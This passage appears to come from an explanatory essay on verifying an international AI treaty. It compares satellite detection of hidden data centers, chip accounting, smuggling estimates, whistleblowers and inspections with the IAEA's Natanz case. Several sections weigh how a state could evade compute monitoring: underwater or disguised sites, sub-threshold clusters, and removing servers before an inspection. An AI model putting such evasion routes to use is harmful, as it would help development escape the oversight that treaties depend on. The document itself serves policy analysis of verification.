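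This advantage for the searchers will shrink. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that now draws 10 megawatts would draw about 1 megawatt in five years, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

The treaty drafts would also require much more monitoring than satellites can provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, would set the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, 625 times smaller than a site of 10,000. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would ban clusters above 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the limit of what satellites can detect. But it would also require licenses for clusters as small as a hundredth of that size.

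### Clymer's image classifier

The 10-megawatt limit rests partly on a single experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

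Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program recognized or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data center. They say that one analysis cannot establish the smallest size that anyone could detect.

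A bigger problem is that Clymer tested the program on known data centers. Somebody has to know that a picture shows a data center before labeling it as one, so the sample could not include a site that was still secret. The results suggest that software can recognize a large, undisguised data center when given a picture of the right place. Someone searching for a hidden site would not know its location, and the owner might have disguised the building.

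### What a lead is worth

Suppose a better program recognizes every data center but also wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. In a country with a million buildings of a suitable size, one of which is the hidden site, the program would flag that site and about 10,000 other buildings. Inspectors visiting ten a week would need about 19 years to check them all.

If an informant said that the site was in a particular industrial park with 100 buildings, the same program would flag the site and about one other building, and the inspectors could visit both in a day. To do as well without the informant, the program would have to wrongly flag only one building in a million.

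A second kind of evidence could shorten the longer list. If a check of electricity records also wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings, independently of the program's errors, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, both methods would wrongly flag many of the same buildings, because a hospital with large chillers also uses a lot of electricity at night.

A wrong lead would send the inspectors to an industrial park with no data center, where they might spend the day at an innocent business, such as the identity-card company that the exiles accused in 2015.

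Epoch AI also relies on leads. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it told readers to expect some sites to be "so obscure" that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. The owners of these sites may not even be trying to hide them.

### What a barely visible site could do

A site near the 10-megawatt limit would matter less if it could not train a powerful model. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give a combined speed for 2,048 H100s that works out at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. Training never reaches a chip's full speed, so assume 40 percent. The time that 10,000 H100s need to perform 10^26 operations is then:

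10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or nearly ten months

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. It also shows the time to reach 10^24 operations, above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
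| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years |

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A site barely large enough to recognize in satellite images could therefore do that much training in about two months, and five times as much in ten.

Ten months of training might not produce a model as good as the best ones of 2026. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a secret project would have to invent, copy or steal them. Developers also need computing for experiments before a final training run. But taking ten months would be less of a handicap under a treaty than now, because competitors who kept to the treaty would have slowed down too.

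A container with 100 H100s could not reach 10^26 operations in any useful time, but it could pass the limit in the strictest draft within a year. A satellite would have almost no chance of identifying the container.

### Data centers under the sea

Teague and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether anyone would notice a computing cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares. No one has built anything close to that size there. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, had 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts.

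Satellites would probably miss a submerged computing site once it was running. Their cameras can't image objects at 30 to 35 meters, the depth at which companies have placed computing capsules, and radar gets almost no echo from submerged objects. In calm water the waste heat could warm the surface by roughly 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius, but along most open coasts the change would be smaller than the natural variation.

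Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the sound would be a lead at best. Inspectors could then map the seabed with sonar from a small underwater vehicle, but Teague and colleagues think a treaty would have to explicitly allow this.

Construction would be the most visible phase. The builders would need large steel pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and a ship to lay the power cable. About 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards in satellite images and track the ships by radar and by the position signals that commercial vessels transmit. As at Natanz, they would have to look during construction.

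Repairs might also expose a hidden site at sea. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. Operators can fix some of these remotely, but others require someone to clean or reconnect a part by hand. Regular visits by ships to the same patch of sea would attract attention.

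Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than underwater. They calculated heat and sound only for the underwater case, so the comparison is a judgment. Still, it suggests that monitors should worry more about ordinary-looking buildings on land, which are also the hardest for satellites to identify.

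### Leads that do not come from images

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Three of its six main methods rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than discovering them itself.

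Several of the leads in these proposals have a counterpart in the Natanz case.

| Lead in AI proposals | Counterpart in the Natanz case | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material | Uranium imported in 1991 and 1.9 kilograms of missing gas |
| Supplier records | Information about Iran's purchases | Support for the reported US suspicion of Natanz |
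| Whistleblowers | The exile group's reported informants in Iran | The location of Natanz, for the public |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Visits to Natanz and Kalaye Electric | Centrifuges at one, particles of enriched uranium at the other |

### Counting chips

Under the chip accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Even a small sample can reveal a diversion. If a state diverted 10,000 of 20 million registered chips, inspectors who checked about 6,000 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. They would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone.

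No such register exists, and public estimates leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could account for much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced. That would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, but most of those chips may belong to small companies that nobody has studied.

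Estimates of chip smuggling show how computing hardware can be accounted for without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing. Allegations in indictments and investigative reporting add up to almost 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which Epoch AI had to guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

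One of the largest cases began when Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. The 50,000 missing processors may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. The IAEA found a similar shortfall in 2003, when a cylinder of uranium gas weighed less than it should have. Iran at first blamed leaking valves.

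The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing a determined state could divert despite such checks. A reader's comment on its post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. The group's members disagreed about this part of their work and remain very uncertain about it.

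### Purchase records and people

Data centers need equipment besides chips, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring purchases of it. A delivery of large chillers to a company with no obvious use for them could suggest a hidden data center, much as Iran's heavy water plant suggested an undeclared reactor.

Outsiders can already do some of this from public records. C4ADS (2026), a research organization, used Chinese government documents, trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These quantities are far smaller than Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the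 total. A purchase record may also lead only to a middleman's office. In 2002, no one could have identified Natanz just from knowing what Iran had ordered.

An insider can identify the building that houses a hidden computing site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes interviewing researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems, and monitoring the black market and chip repair shops. It predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only if worry about AI were widespread. But the staff of a secret project might not share that worry, since the state would presumably choose them for their loyalty.

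The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people are involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of those who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking up, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of the work of developing AI, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

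Rewards and protection could encourage more insiders to report hidden sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. A treaty could also give employees regular private contact with inspectors, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the exile group's account is true, the people who told it about Natanz had no such arrangement and took a much greater risk.

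### Inspecting a suspect site

Inspectors would eventually have to go inside a suspected site. They would also need access to declared data centers, because a state could keep undeclared chips there. Satellite images can't help much with this, since a declared data center is supposed to have cooling and a large power supply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends checking the building against its design to find secret rooms, using video cameras in areas that supposedly contain no chips, and watching what leaves the site during a visit.

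Inspectors' access would depend on the owner, as it did at Kalaye Electric, where Iran delayed sampling for five months and altered the premises in the meantime. A similar delay at a data center would probably harm the investigation more.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium dust was still on the surfaces at Kalaye Electric about eight months after Iran had removed the test equipment. Chips leave no comparable residue. If the owner of a hidden computing site moved the servers out before inspectors arrived, heavy cables and cooling-water pipes might remain and would suggest that computers had been there. To learn how many there had been and whether they had trained a model, inspectors would have to rely on electricity bills, delivery records and the memories of the staff, because swabs could not show either.

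A trained AI model is also easier to move than enriched uranium. Iran's uranium has a known weight and sits in containers that inspectors can count when Iran gives them access. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy to a site in another country. Inspectors who later found the data center would still not know how many copies existed.

The supply of chips is much easier to control than that of uranium or centrifuges. Iran mined uranium at home and learned to make centrifuge components in a workshop in Tehran. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC alone makes almost all of the advanced processors, that three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible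 today.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would search for data centers but put more effort into tracking chips. Tracking works best for chips that factories have not yet sold. Customers already own millions of others, and a treaty would have to rely on them to declare these chips, much as the IAEA relied on Iran to declare the uranium it imported in 1991.

The IAEA also had a legal relationship with Iran before Natanz became public, which let ElBaradei ask Iran about a press report and arrange a visit. An analyst who spotted a suspected data center today could publish the picture, as the Institute did, but no international body has the right to inspect the site.
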